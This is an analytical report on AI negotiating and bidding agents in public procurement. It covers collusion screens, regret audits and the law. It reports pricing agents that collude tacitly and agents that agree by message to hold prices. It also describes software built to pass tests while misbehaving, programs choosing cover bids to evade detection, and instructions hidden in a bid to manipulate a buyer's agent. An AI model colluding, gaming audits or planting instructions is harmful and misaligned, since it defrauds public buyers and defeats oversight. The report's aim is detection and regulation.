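Publishing results late could be a reasonable compromise only if the delay were long. If rivals learn of a price cut only after k monthly tenders, the supplier that made it can win all of them before a price war starts. Holding the high price remains worthwhile as long as δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. At the same rate of discounting, collusion survives delays of up to a year among five suppliers and up to three years between two. A delay of a few months would therefore reduce accountability without doing much to discourage collusion.

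Suppliers would often find out sooner anyway, for example from the summary that a British council sends bidders before signing the contract. Even without that summary, a supplier that expects to win one tender in five has only a 7% chance of losing 12 in a row, so a streak that long would make it suspicious.

The council has more freedom to delay publishing details that the public doesn't need immediately. It can keep bidders' names and the number of bids secret until the deadline, and hold back the losing bids for longer than the winner's name and price. Holding back losing bids matters most when colluders take turns winning, because those bids show whether each firm submitted the cover bid it had promised. The council can still give an auditor or competition authority the full record at once, since this doesn't help suppliers collude.

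Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won may make collusion harder, depending on their software. Memoryless Q-learning agents competed when given this information, but GPT-4 agents given it still earned collusive profits under one of the two instructions. A council that doesn't know what software its suppliers use has little reason to publish more than accountability requires in the hope that their agents will compete harder.

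### When to negotiate instead

Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996 that, under fairly general conditions, a simple auction with one extra serious bidder is worth more than the best possible negotiation without that bidder. With the same range of salt costs and only one supplier, the council does best by offering 80 and refusing to go higher. The supplier accepts half the time, so the council saves an average of 10 a tonne. An auction with two suppliers saves an average of 13.30 and requires no bargaining skill. Officials may therefore do better to spend their time finding a second supplier than improving the negotiating agent.

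The theorem assumes that the bidders compete. If both suppliers' agents refuse to go below 100, the auction saves nothing, and a firm offer of 80 becomes the better choice. The theorem also assumes that the goods are fixed, which is more realistic for salt than for a hospital building.

In 2009, Patrick Bajari, Robert McMillan and Steven Tadelis published a study of private building contracts awarded in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Buyers negotiated almost half of these contracts rather than auctioning them. The researchers concluded that auctions perform poorly when projects are complex, the design is incomplete and few bidders are available. Auctions also discourage suppliers from sharing their expertise, since a firm that points out a flaw in the plans before bidding gives that knowledge to its rivals. A council that auctions an unfinished design may get a low price and then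 pay for a long series of changes.

AI agents add another option, because a buyer can cheaply run many negotiations at once. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, modelled a buyer that needs one item before a deadline and offers several sellers the same maximum price. If each seller accepts with probability q, independently of the others, then m simultaneous negotiations produce at least one agreement with probability

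1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

On the assumed range of salt costs, each supplier accepts with probability q = 0.3 if the council will pay up to 72. With five suppliers, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. With only one supplier, the council would have to offer about 93 for the same chance. Xu and Zhu describe this as replacing concessions with parallel search. A common maximum price also fits a public buyer's duty to treat suppliers alike.

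Each further negotiation raises the chance of success by less, from 30 percentage points for the first to 5 for a sixth, but still takes computing time and a supplier's attention. With five suppliers, there is also a 47% chance that at least two accept, which may leave the council with more agreements than it can use. Xu and Zhu include a cost for each surplus agreement, and a public buyer would need a published rule for choosing between firms that had accepted the same price. In one example with 20 eligible sellers, the most profitable plan was to approach 13 at a price that each had a 16% chance of accepting, which gave an overall chance of success of 90%.

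The model applies only if the council has no time for a second attempt. Xu and Zhu note that if the council could retry quickly at almost no cost, approaching suppliers one after another would work at least as well. Parallel negotiation therefore makes more sense during a cold snap, when the council must buy quickly, than in July, when it can wait.

It also depends on the sellers being independent. When Xu and Zhu made sellers' minimum prices strongly correlated, at 0.7, a plan that ignored the correlation earned 0.042 instead of 0.519, on a scale where the average seller's minimum price is 1. A plan that allowed for it approached four sellers instead of 14, offered them more and earned 0.169. A rise in fuel prices could link salt suppliers' minimum prices in this way by affecting them all at once. If the five suppliers' agents are all holding their prices at 90, they will all refuse 72,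 however many negotiations the council runs.

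## Can bid records reveal collusion between agents?

Bid records can show that suppliers are not competing, but they rarely show why. The strongest tests look for choices that a competing firm would not make, such as passing up an easy profit. Some of these tests should also work on AI agents that keep prices high without an agreement, while others depend on evidence that only a cartel leaves. Almost all the evidence on these tests comes from building and school milk contracts, where people decided the bids.

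### How a screen works

A screen is a statistical test that flags bidding patterns that competition would rarely produce. One of the simplest measures how far apart the bids are relative to their average:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the bids / mean of the bids

Suppose three firms bid 98, 99 and 100 for a small repair job. The mean is 99 and the standard deviation is 1, so the coefficient of variation is 1.0%. If they bid 84, 95 and 106, the mean is 95, the standard deviation is 11 and the coefficient is 11.6%.

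Closely bunched bids are suspicious because firms with different depots, wages and workloads should arrive at different prices. A firm submitting a cover bid, which is meant to lose, only needs to bid a little above the chosen winner, so it doesn't have to work out its own costs.

A cartel may also leave a gap between the winner and everyone else, so that no cover bid wins by mistake. Another screen compares this gap with the spread of the losing bids:

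relative distance = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) / standard deviation of the losing bids

For bids of 90, 95, 95.50 and 96, the gap is 5 and the losing bids have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the relative distance is 10. It is only 1.4 for both sets of repair bids, because each set is evenly spaced. One screen can therefore flag a tender that the other does not. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), which looks for cartels in railway contracts, uses both the spread of all the bids and the spread of the losing bids.

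### Stronger tests from Japan

A low coefficient of variation has many innocent explanations. Economists studying Japanese building contracts have looked for patterns that are harder to explain away.

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022), in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, used the Japanese national government's rebidding rule. The government set a secret price limit for each contract. If every bid exceeded the limit, officials announced the lowest bid and asked the same firms to bid again, typically about half an hour later.

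Suppose the secret limit for a salt contract is 85 and the two lowest first-round bids are 90 and 90.50. The two suppliers probably have similar costs, so each should be about equally likely to bid lower in the second round. The supplier that bid 90.50 has a small advantage because it knows that a rival is just below it, while the other supplier doesn't know that anyone is close.

In a 2014 draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi examined 2,160 auctions in which the two lowest first-round bids differed by less than 1% of the limit. The second-lowest bidder undercut the lowest in the next round in 56 of them (2.6%). When the second- and third-lowest bids had been equally close, the third-lowest bidder undercut the second 49.0% of the time. Differences in cost can't easily explain why the two lowest bidders almost always kept their order while the second and third kept theirs only about half the time.

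The runner-up also lost hundreds of second rounds by a tiny margin but won very few by a similarly small margin, which suggests that it knew what its rival would bid. The pattern also appeared in auctions where the runner-up made a much lower bid in a third round, so it had room to cut its price enough to win the second.

The published study covers about 42,000 auctions worth about $40 billion. It identifies more than 1,000 firms whose conduct was inconsistent with competition. These firms won about 37% of the projects.

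Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, developed a test that doesn't need a second round. They used about 7,100 city auctions and 78,000 national ones, and measured how far each bid was from the lowest rival bid, as a share of the price limit. Very few bids fell just above the winning one, so winners could often have asked for slightly more and still won.

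Let D(0) be a firm's chance of winning with the bids it made, and D(ρ) its chance if it had raised every bid by a fraction ρ. A firm that maximises its profit in each auction must satisfy

(1 + ρ) × D(ρ) ≤ D(0)

If a competing supplier raises its bids slightly, its chance of winning should fall at least in proportion. Otherwise, it could have earned more revenue for no more work by bidding higher. Suppose a salt supplier wins 20% of tenders by bidding 90 a tonne. A 1% increase should reduce its chance to 19.8% or less. If its nearest rival almost always bids above 92, the supplier's chance stays at about 20%, and it is giving up 0.90 a tonne for no competitive reason.

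Chassang and colleagues also found that in both sets of auctions, a firm would have more than quadrupled its chance of winning by bidding 2% less. Competing firms would pass up that opportunity only if their margins were very thin.

The two tests work best together. Low costs could explain why a firm didn't risk a higher bid, and high costs could explain why it didn't make a lower one, but a firm's costs can't be both low and high. In the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, the test of higher bids alone implied that at most 87% of bidding decisions could have been competitive. Adding the test of lower bids lowered that limit to 40%, assuming that firms earned a markup of at least 2.5%.

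Chassang and colleagues looked for the missing close bids in the bidding of four cartels that Japan's competition authority had pursued. In three, the pattern disappeared after the investigation began. The firms in the fourth initially denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time. But the test assumes that winning one contract doesn't affect a firm's costs on the next, so a firm with few lorries might fail it without colluding.

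### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Cartels often take turns winning or leave each contract to the firm that already has it. Competition can produce the same patterns, because a busy firm has higher costs and an incumbent knows the job. In *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (2022), Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. When competing firms submit almost equal bids, which one wins is close to random, so narrow winners should be incumbents about as often as narrow losers.

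The researchers first compared narrow winners with narrow losers in auctions for school milk contracts in Ohio. Dairies near Cincinnati had agreed not to undercut whichever of them already supplied a school district. Excluding two years when the agreement broke down, incumbents won 86% of the cartel's auctions, compared with 81% of auctions without cartel members. That difference is too small to reveal much. But in the cartel's auctions, narrow winners were 38 percentage points more likely to be incumbents than narrow losers were. In the other auctions the gap was 7 points, which could easily be chance.

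They then examined about 11,000 municipal auctions in Japan's Tohoku region, choosing cities where the missing-bids test didn't apply. Firms that narrowly won had a smaller backlog of work than firms that narrowly lost, and were 18 percentage points more likely to be incumbents. The difference in backlog was concentrated among high bids, as one would expect if collusion had raised them. There was no such difference between firms that narrowly came second and firms that narrowly came third, whose order wouldn't matter to a cartel.

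Cartels can adapt once they know about a test. To pass this one, a cartel could tell the chosen winner to bid well below everyone else, but that would leave the gap that Chassang and colleagues look for. Kawai and colleagues argue that screens with very few false alarms can only make collusion harder, even if firms know about them. But firms that start passing a screen may still be colluding. In a paper on regulatory compliance, Kawai and Nakabayashi found that firms changed their bidding after an intervention, and concluded that they were probably still colluding and hiding the evidence.

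### Machine-learning detectors

A machine-learning detector combines several screens. Its developer trains it on tenders already labelled as rigged or competitive, and it learns which combinations of screen values distinguish the two.

*Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels* (Huber, Imhof and Ishii, 2022) used construction tenders from Okinawa, where Japan's competition authority had sanctioned 152 firms. The cartel's members met before each tender and agreed on a winner and its price. Each of the others then made up a higher bid on its own. Detectors trained and tested on these tenders classified 88% to 97% of them correctly.

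Huber and colleagues trained detectors on Swiss tenders and tested them on Japanese ones, and vice versa. The detectors did worse than when they were trained and tested on tenders from the same country. The best method, which combines six algorithms, still classified 82% to 87% of tenders correctly, but in some cases its accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points between rigged and competitive tenders.

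Part of the problem was that Okinawa announced a price limit and rejected any bid above it, which pushed honest bids together until they resembled rigged Swiss ones. When Huber and colleagues subtracted each country's average from its screen values, accuracy rose to between 85% and 90% and the imbalance disappeared. A competition authority could make this correction without knowing which tenders were rigged, but it would work less well if nearly all of them were, because the average would then mostly reflect rigged bids. A council that announces a price limit for salt should also expect honest bids to look more suspicious.

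García Rodríguez and colleagues also combined screens with machine learning in a 2022 study of cartels from several countries. *Public procurement cartels* (2026) reports that accuracy was 97% for a single cartel but 70% to 84% across different cartel types and countries.

Newer detectors also use the links between tenders. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) connects tenders that had many bidders in common. If suppliers A, B, C and D bid for salt in January and A, B, C and E bid in February, the tenders share three of the five firms, a similarity of 0.6. The detector gives a connection more weight when the similarity is higher and the tenders are closer in time, so a pattern among the same firms matters more than one odd-looking tender.

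The table compares the accuracy of these detectors. It includes an earlier one that Imhof and colleagues describe, which turns interactions between firms into images and classifies the images.

| Detector | One cartel or country | Across cartels or countries |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | 88–97% | 82–87%, or 85–90% after subtracting averages |
| *Public procurement cartels* | 97% | 70–84% |
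| Image-based detector | 95% | 84% |
| Imhof and colleagues | Not the aim | 91% for Switzerland and Okinawa, 84% with more countries |

The network detector did poorly on a US milk market, where collusion hardly changed how the bids were distributed. Kawai and colleagues saw a similar problem in Ohio, where the winning margins looked ordinary and only the winners' identities revealed the cartel. Collusion is also harder to detect when some bidders are outside the cartel. Imhof and colleagues report that one method's accuracy fell from 84% when every bidder belonged to the cartel to between 61% and 77% when some did not.

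### From a flag to a proven case

Several competition authorities already use screens. South Korea's Bid Rigging Indicator Analysis System (BRIAS) scores tenders on signs such as few bidders and a winning price close to the buyer's estimate. Chassang and colleagues also list Brazil, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States among the users. Spain's competition authority has developed its own machine-learning tool, and a Chinese plan from February 2026 provides for using AI to detect collusive bidding. All of the tests above need data on losing bids, which the UK doesn't collect centrally.

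Statistical tests can flag suspicious bidding, but investigators still need direct evidence, such as testimony or records of communication, to prove collusion. Kawai and Nakabayashi's tests flagged more than 1,000 firms, but Japan's competition authority prosecuted only about 90 over auctions in that period. It has charged nobody over the Tohoku auctions. Some of the flagged firms may be innocent, and others may never have faced an investigation. Kawai and colleagues cite a Swiss case that began with statistical screens and ended in a successful prosecution.

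Because few tenders are rigged, individual flags are less reliable than the accuracy figures suggest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged, which is close to the minimum of about 5% that Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto estimate for Indonesia's electronic tenders in *A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions*. If a screen catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 honest tenders, only about 30% of its 135 flags are correct.

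This screen classifies 89.5% of the tenders correctly, about as many as the detectors in the table, but a screen that never flagged anything would classify 95% correctly. With the same error rates, 89% of the alarms would be correct if half the tenders were rigged rather than 5%. A detector tested on a known cartel can therefore look much more reliable than it would be in ordinary use.

A second, independent test with the same error rates would reduce the 135 alarms to about 42, of which 32 would be correct. Two tests of the same bids are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real improvement would be smaller. An alarm that is correct 30% of the time is too weak a reason to exclude a supplier, but it may justify inviting a new bidder or asking the competition authority to examine the records.

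### What changes when agents bid

Agents can submit closely bunched bids without colluding. Suppose three salt suppliers buy from the same port, and their agents add a haulage charge linked to the price of diesel. They bid 66, 66.50 and 67. The coefficient of variation is 0.8%, lower than for the suspicious repair bids, although the prices are competitive. Agents built on the same model may also bid alike, though the measured effect was small. Agents are likely to be used first in markets where suppliers already price by formula, so a screen trained on human bids could raise many false alarms there.

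Software can also help a cartel hide. A salesperson who invents cover bids tends to leave a pattern, but a program could choose cover bids that match the spread of bids in honest tenders. It could also randomise the winner's margin so that no gap appears.

These tests can miss tacit collusion, which involves no chosen winner and no cover bids. Suppose two agents both bid 90 every month. If the council rejected both bids and asked for new ones, either agent might submit the lower bid, so the rebidding test would find nothing. There would also be no gap above the winning bid. Comparing narrow winners and losers would reveal the collusion only if the agents took turns winning.

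A more useful test here seems to be whether an agent would have earned more by bidding slightly lower. With costs of 60 a tonne, each agent earned an average of 15 a tonne by bidding 90, but would have earned 29.90 by bidding 89.90. In a single contest, only a supplier with costs of at least 89.80 would have had no reason to make that cut. The council can apply this test without knowing whether the agents agreed on anything, but it needs some evidence about costs to rule out thin margins.

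Checking each bidder's prices separately would also miss agents whose bids rise and fall together. Xu and colleagues prove that if each agent's own bids follow the same pattern as under competition, a check of this kind that wrongly flags 5% of honest agents also flags only 5% of coordinating ones, no matter how many bids the auditor collects.

Comparing pairs of bidders can reveal coordination, but honest bids may also be strongly correlated. In 24 days of Ethereum auctions, a screen would have had to ignore correlations below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81 to wrongly flag only 5% of innocent pairs. The exact threshold depended on which pairs counted as innocent. A longer record didn't lower it, because the correlations were real and not caused by a small sample. The most suspicious pairs, with correlations of up to 0.99, were names used by the same operator, which is lawful in those auctions.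 The threshold for salt suppliers could be quite different.

### Rerunning an agent

An agent leaves better evidence than a sales manager does. If the supplier keeps logs, an investigator can see what the agent knew when it made each bid, and can rerun it with one thing changed. If an agent selling salt bid 90 in January after reading a year of award notices, the investigator could remove the rivals' past prices and run it again. If the bid fell to 70, those prices had evidently helped keep it high. That still wouldn't prove collusion, because past prices also contain information about costs.

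Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that tests like this can clear an agent. A pricing algorithm may receive so many kinds of input that an investigator can try only a tiny fraction. A developer could also design it to behave well when it detects a test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions. Reading the source code is expensive, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found that reading a language model's written reasoning can't reliably detect collusion on its own either.

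### Auditing an agent by its regret

Hartline and colleagues propose checking what the agent did in real use. Their audit measures calibrated regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with a better one while its rivals' prices stayed the same. An agent that responds well to its market should have little regret after enough rounds, whereas one that keeps passing up profitable price cuts will have a lot.

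Suppose a supplier's agent with costs of 60 bids in 20 salt tenders. Bids must be whole numbers, and a draw decides ties.

| Tenders | Rival's bid | Agent's bid | Average profit a tonne | Best replacement | Profit with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 15 | 89 | 29 |
| 10 | 76 | 75 | 15 | None | 15 |

The agent's regret is 14 a tonne in half the tenders and zero in the rest. The average, 7 a tonne, is large enough to fail any reasonable audit.

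A simpler audit would compare the agent's profit with the best it could have earned from one fixed bid. Bidding 75 every time would have earned 15 a tonne, and bidding 89 every time would have earned 14.50. The agent averaged 15, so it would pass with no regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that two sellers can also pass this simpler audit when one manipulates the other's learning algorithm into charging high prices.

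The audit needs detailed logs because nobody ordinarily knows how much a seller would have sold at a price it didn't charge. The auditor needs each price charged, the resulting sales and the probability that the algorithm would choose each possible price. The 2024 version of the audit required the algorithm to have some chance of choosing every possible price. The 2025 version drops this requirement and makes worst-case assumptions about prices the algorithm had no chance of choosing.

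It also needs a lot of data. If an algorithm has ten possible prices, each price it uses comes up at least 5% of the time, and the auditor's threshold for acceptable regret is a tenth of the highest price, the formula in the 2025 paper guarantees 95% reliability after about 73 million rounds. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a monthly tender would produce only 120 rounds in ten years.

Tenders are easier to audit than shops in one way, because the auditor can see from the losing bids which other prices would have won, without having to estimate. If the rival bid 90, a bid of 89 would have won. The audit then closely resembles the test by Chassang and colleagues, applied to one agent. It still needs many tenders, because almost any bidder looks careless in hindsight. A supplier that honestly bid 70 without knowing that its rival would bid 80 could have won at 79, so it appears to have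 missed 9 a tonne.

### What a regret audit can miss

An audit can also go wrong if the auditor doesn't know the supplier's costs. Hartline and colleagues let the auditor assume whichever plausible cost is most favorable to the agent. In a 2025 simulation, two Q-learning sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but about 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit at its true cost but pass at the assumed one.

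A salt agent that always tied at 90 would have no regret if the auditor accepted that its costs were 88. The agent in the table couldn't claim costs of 88, because it also bid 75 and would have lost 13 a tonne on those contracts. The assumed cost has to fit all of an agent's bids, so an agent whose prices vary is harder to excuse. Public buyers may be able to narrow the range of plausible costs further with fuel prices, port prices and past contracts.

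Xu and colleagues suggest that audits may miss collusion even with better cost data. Honest bidders also make unpredictable choices that look like mistakes in hindsight, so an auditor has to tolerate some regret. In their simulations, agents whose bids moved together had no more regret than honest ones, so an audit lenient enough to pass the honest agents would also pass the coordinating ones. This result depends on how much of the variation in honest bids is really error.

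Failing the audit does not prove collusion either, because an agent that learns badly, as the Q-learning agents may have done, can also have high regret. The audit does not distinguish this agent from one that keeps its bids high to avoid a price war, but a court may need to.

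## What do procurement and competition law say about deals between agents?

Procurement law generally lets a public buyer use a negotiating agent if the procedure allows negotiation and an official takes responsibility for the result. A supplier usually has to honour what its agent offers, but a public body can often argue that only an official had the authority to bind it. Competition law forbids suppliers from using their agents to rig bids, but usually permits agents to keep prices high just by reacting to each other's published prices. Courts have hardly begun to apply these rules to AI agents, so some of these answers rest on older cases about people and simpler software.

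### May a public buyer let an agent negotiate?

In the European Union, the main obstacle to deals between agents is the restriction on negotiation. The 2014 directive that still governs most public contracts allows a buyer to negotiate with competing bidders only in certain situations, such as when the contract includes design work or an ordinary tender has produced no acceptable bid. Its preamble rules out negotiation for off-the-shelf goods that many firms can supply, such as road salt. If a salt contract were large enough for the directive to apply, a council that let its agent bargain over the price would probably break the rules, even if the agent worked perfectly.

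Where the directive allows negotiation, the buyer can't bargain over its minimum requirements or award criteria. It must tell every remaining bidder about any change to the specification, and it can't pass on a bidder's confidential information without that bidder's specific consent. If one supplier has offered 75 a tonne, the council's agent can refuse to pay another supplier more than 75, but it may not be allowed to explain why.

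EU law already gives software a large role in electronic auctions. The buyer's system re-ranks the bids by a published formula whenever a supplier improves its offer. It must let bidders see their own rank at any moment and keep their names hidden. This role is easy to defend because the formula leaves the software no discretion, whereas a negotiating agent would have some.

The proposed EU regulation would remove the main obstacle by allowing negotiation in every procedure. It would also cut the procedures from five to three, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules*. One of the three, the dynamic procedure, would suit monthly salt orders. Loyens & Loeff explain that suppliers would join a pool and the buyer would invite them to bid or negotiate for each contract, choosing at random if too many came forward. Random selection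 from a large enough pool would make it harder for suppliers' agents to take turns winning, because no supplier could count on an invitation.

National ministers debated the proposal on 3 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). Even if Parliament and the Council agreed quickly, a local council could hardly use the rules before 2029 because of the two-year delay before they apply.

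The directive doesn't require a person to conduct the negotiation, but officials may still have to make the decisions. Osborne Clarke's *AI and public procurement in Spain* (2025) describes the emerging idea of a "humanity reserve", under which, if the law requires the buyer's own assessment, software can assist but can't decide. On this view, an agent could collect better offers for salt, but an official would have to judge whether a supplier's delivery plan was adequate.

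The UK's Procurement Act 2023 leaves more room for negotiation. Under the competitive flexible procedure, a council can negotiate over purchases as simple as salt or as complex as a hospital, as long as the procedure is proportionate to the contract. It must treat suppliers the same unless a difference between them justifies treating them differently. If its agent granted one firm later payment because that firm's messages were more persuasive, this would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

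In the United States, federal officials normally negotiate only with bidders in the "competitive range", meaning those with the best-rated proposals. The long-standing text of Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main federal purchasing rulebook, forbids officials to favour one bidder or to reveal a bidder's price without its permission. They may tell a supplier that its price looks too high, and they may tell all bidders what price the government's own research suggests is reasonable. A federal agent buying salt could therefore tell every bidder that 72 looks reasonable, but it couldn't tell one of them that a rival had bid 75. A separate statute forbids officials to disclose bid information before the award.

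The government is rewriting Part 15, and the council responsible for the FAR has issued new model text for it, according to Edwards (2025) in *FAR Council Issues Changes to 8 Parts of Acquisition Regulation*. AIA, the American aerospace industry's trade association, points out that the revision dropped wording that allowed exchanges with bidders before officials set the competitive range. An agent that questioned every bidder as soon as the proposals arrived would therefore have a weaker legal basis than before. Formal rulemaking began in June 2026, but the four proposed rules discussed in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) do not cover Part 15.

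Neither text deals with AI in bid evaluation. On 27 October 2026, Federal News Network reported that industry and legal experts had urged the FAR Council to set standards for AI in federal procurement. A new GSA policy does not fill this gap because it deals with the government's purchases of AI (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). For now, a losing bidder has to rely on general principles, chiefly that an evaluation must be reasonable, follow the announced criteria and leave a record that explains the result. An agency could struggle to provide such a record if its only explanation for a score was a language model's output.

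### Does the agent's deal bind anyone?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't be a party to a contract or an agent in the legal sense. Courts ask whether its actions count as those of the organisation using it, and for a private supplier they usually do. US federal law, for example, accepts contracts formed by software on both sides, provided that each program's actions are attributable to the party it commits. A salt supplier whose software submits a bid of 66 is normally held to that price, even if its sales manager would have asked for 70.

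Public bodies have stricter rules about who can commit them. In the US federal government, only an official with contracting authority can do so. The Supreme Court held in 1947 that anyone who deals with the government bears the risk that the person they deal with lacks authority. If a federal agency's software "accepts" a price of 75, a supplier that ships the goods before a contracting officer has signed risks finding that the agency is not bound.

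In England and Wales, the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council delegate its functions to a committee, an officer or another council. Software is not on that list, so the council would have to authorise an officer who then used the agent. The Act also protects suppliers when a council breaks its own contract rules. If those rules required three quotes and the council's agent obtained only one, the contract would still be valid.

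A council that must wait eight working days before signing a larger contract can't let its agent conclude the deal during the negotiation, and a court can set aside a contract signed before a mandatory wait ends. Orders under a framework agreement are generally exempt from the wait, which is another reason an agent would be easier to use for them.

Mistakes are harder to deal with because the law on them usually depends on what somebody knew. In the leading case, a fault in 2017 at the Singapore-based cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let the trading firm B2C2's software sell ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that it had no right to do so. Because the programs only followed their code, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known, and found that the programmer had not known another party would be trading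 by mistake.

That test suits a fixed bidding script better than a language model. If a programmer sets a supplier's script to quote 700 whenever no rival appears, the programmer's purpose is easy to investigate. But when a language model quotes 700 for salt worth 70 and the council's agent accepts, perhaps nobody on either side knew about the price until the invoice arrived.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid just because no person reviewed what the software did. The parties can agree on how to attribute the software's actions. If they haven't, an action counts as that of the party that used the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. But the other side can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other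 side knew or should have known this.

In the example, a supplier should know that no council expects to pay 700 a tonne, so it couldn't enforce that price. It also couldn't rely on an acceptance it obtained by hiding instructions in its bid. But if the council's agent agreed to 96 because it bargained badly, the council would have to pay, because that price is within the agent's limit and buyers often make poor deals.

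The model law has no force until a country enacts it, and it doesn't cover who may commit a public body to a contract. Until a country's law is clearer, a public body can settle most of these questions by stating in the tender documents when an agent's acceptance becomes binding.

### Why high prices alone are not illegal

The EU treaty prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition. It also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms have some contact and knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching a full agreement. UK law uses the same two categories. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a "contract, combination or conspiracy". Under all three, whoever brings a case has to show that the suppliers did more than make separate decisions, and a high price alone is not enough to show that.

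A sensible firm can't ignore its rivals, so EU competition law lets it respond to them. In a 1975 case about sugar, the EU's Court of Justice held that firms may adapt intelligently to what competitors do, but may not have contact intended to influence them. In 1993 it annulled most of a decision against wood pulp producers that had announced similar prices at similar times. It held that parallel prices could prove a concerted practice only if collusion was the only plausible explanation, and found that the structure of the market was another plausible explanation.

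The US Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful, and ruled in 2007 that parallel conduct and an unsupported claim of conspiracy are not enough to start a case. Claimants also need evidence such as messages between rivals or decisions that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. The statistical tests for missed profits can supply some of this evidence.

Competition authorities have said that firms are answerable for their software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's control, so the firm is liable for what the algorithm does. In March 2024, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission filed a statement in a private price-fixing case saying that hotels can't use algorithms to evade antitrust law (Jain and Kiran, 2025, *Is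 the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*). In guidance published that November, the Department of Justice told prosecutors to examine how firms manage the antitrust risks of AI and pricing software. These statements don't remove the need for an agreement or concerted practice.

### When a software provider supplies the missing link

Rivals that never speak to one another may still coordinate through a company they all deal with. The best-known case involves RealPage, whose software recommended rents to American landlords. The Department of Justice and eight states sued it in 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, and that its software used this data to recommend rents to all of them, which weakened competition between them. Each landlord's agreement with RealPage could provide the coordination that the law requires if the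 landlord knew that its rivals were doing the same.

RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Under the proposed terms, its software could not use competitors' private data to set current rents, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement binds only RealPage, and its terms concern private data. A salt supplier's agent can get last month's winning price from a public award notice.

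Using the same software as a competitor isn't illegal in itself. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that used the same company's pricing software. The claimants no longer alleged that the hotels had agreed with one another or pooled confidential data, and the court held that separate licences for the software did not restrain competition.

California has made such cases easier to bring. A state law in force since January 2026 prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The term covers any method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices or terms. Claimants no longer need to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action for their case to proceed.

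California's definition of a common pricing algorithm covers tools that use public data as well as private data. If two salt suppliers rented the same bidding agent and it read public award notices, the agent could meet that definition. To prove that using it was illegal, a claimant would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

In the closest European case, three firms bid for a public contract to supply food to schools in the Latvian town of Jūrmala, and the same outside consultant worked on all three bids. The consultant set the second firm's prices about 5% below the first's, and the third's about 5% below the second's. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a bidder is liable for what an independent consultant does if the consultant was really working under the bidder's direction or control, if the bidder knew of the collusion and meant to contribute to it, or if the bidder could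 reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to an AI bidding service.

### Four ways to reach a price of 90

Suppose four salt suppliers, each with costs of 60 a tonne, all bid about 90 for a council contract. The legal position depends on how the bids came to be this high, although the council overpays by the same amount in every case.

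If the suppliers' managers agreed on the price and told their agents to bid it, this is bid rigging, just as it would be without the software. In 2016 the CMA fined Trod, an online poster seller that had agreed with a competitor not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The software also left evidence, since it is hard to give an innocent reason for a program that undercuts everyone except one named rival. In the United States and the UK, individuals who rig bids can go to prison.

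If the suppliers use one pricing service, the legal result depends on what the service does and what they know about it. A service that receives each firm's planned bid and recommends 90 to all of them resembles the Latvian consultant. Suppliers that know how it works would face a serious risk of liability under EU and UK law, and probably under US law. If the suppliers use the same language model, but with separate instructions and no shared private data, a claimant would have a weak case.

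The law is least settled when suppliers' agents message each other without being told to. Suppose one writes "we'd rather not go below 90 this month" and another agrees. Under EU law, a firm can be liable for an employee's cartel contacts even if its management knew nothing about them. The Commission compares algorithms to employees, which suggests that the suppliers would be liable here too. But an employee knows what a cartel is, and a court might hesitate to treat a program's messages as knowing cooperation.

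US courts look for a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", so if agents made the deal, a judge would have to decide whose consciousness counts. Criminal charges would be especially difficult without a person who knew about the deal. That would change if a manager read the agents' messages and left the agent running. In a 2016 Lithuanian case, an online booking system told travel agencies it was capping discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies aware of the message had joined in, unless they had objected publicly, reported it or produced other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts.

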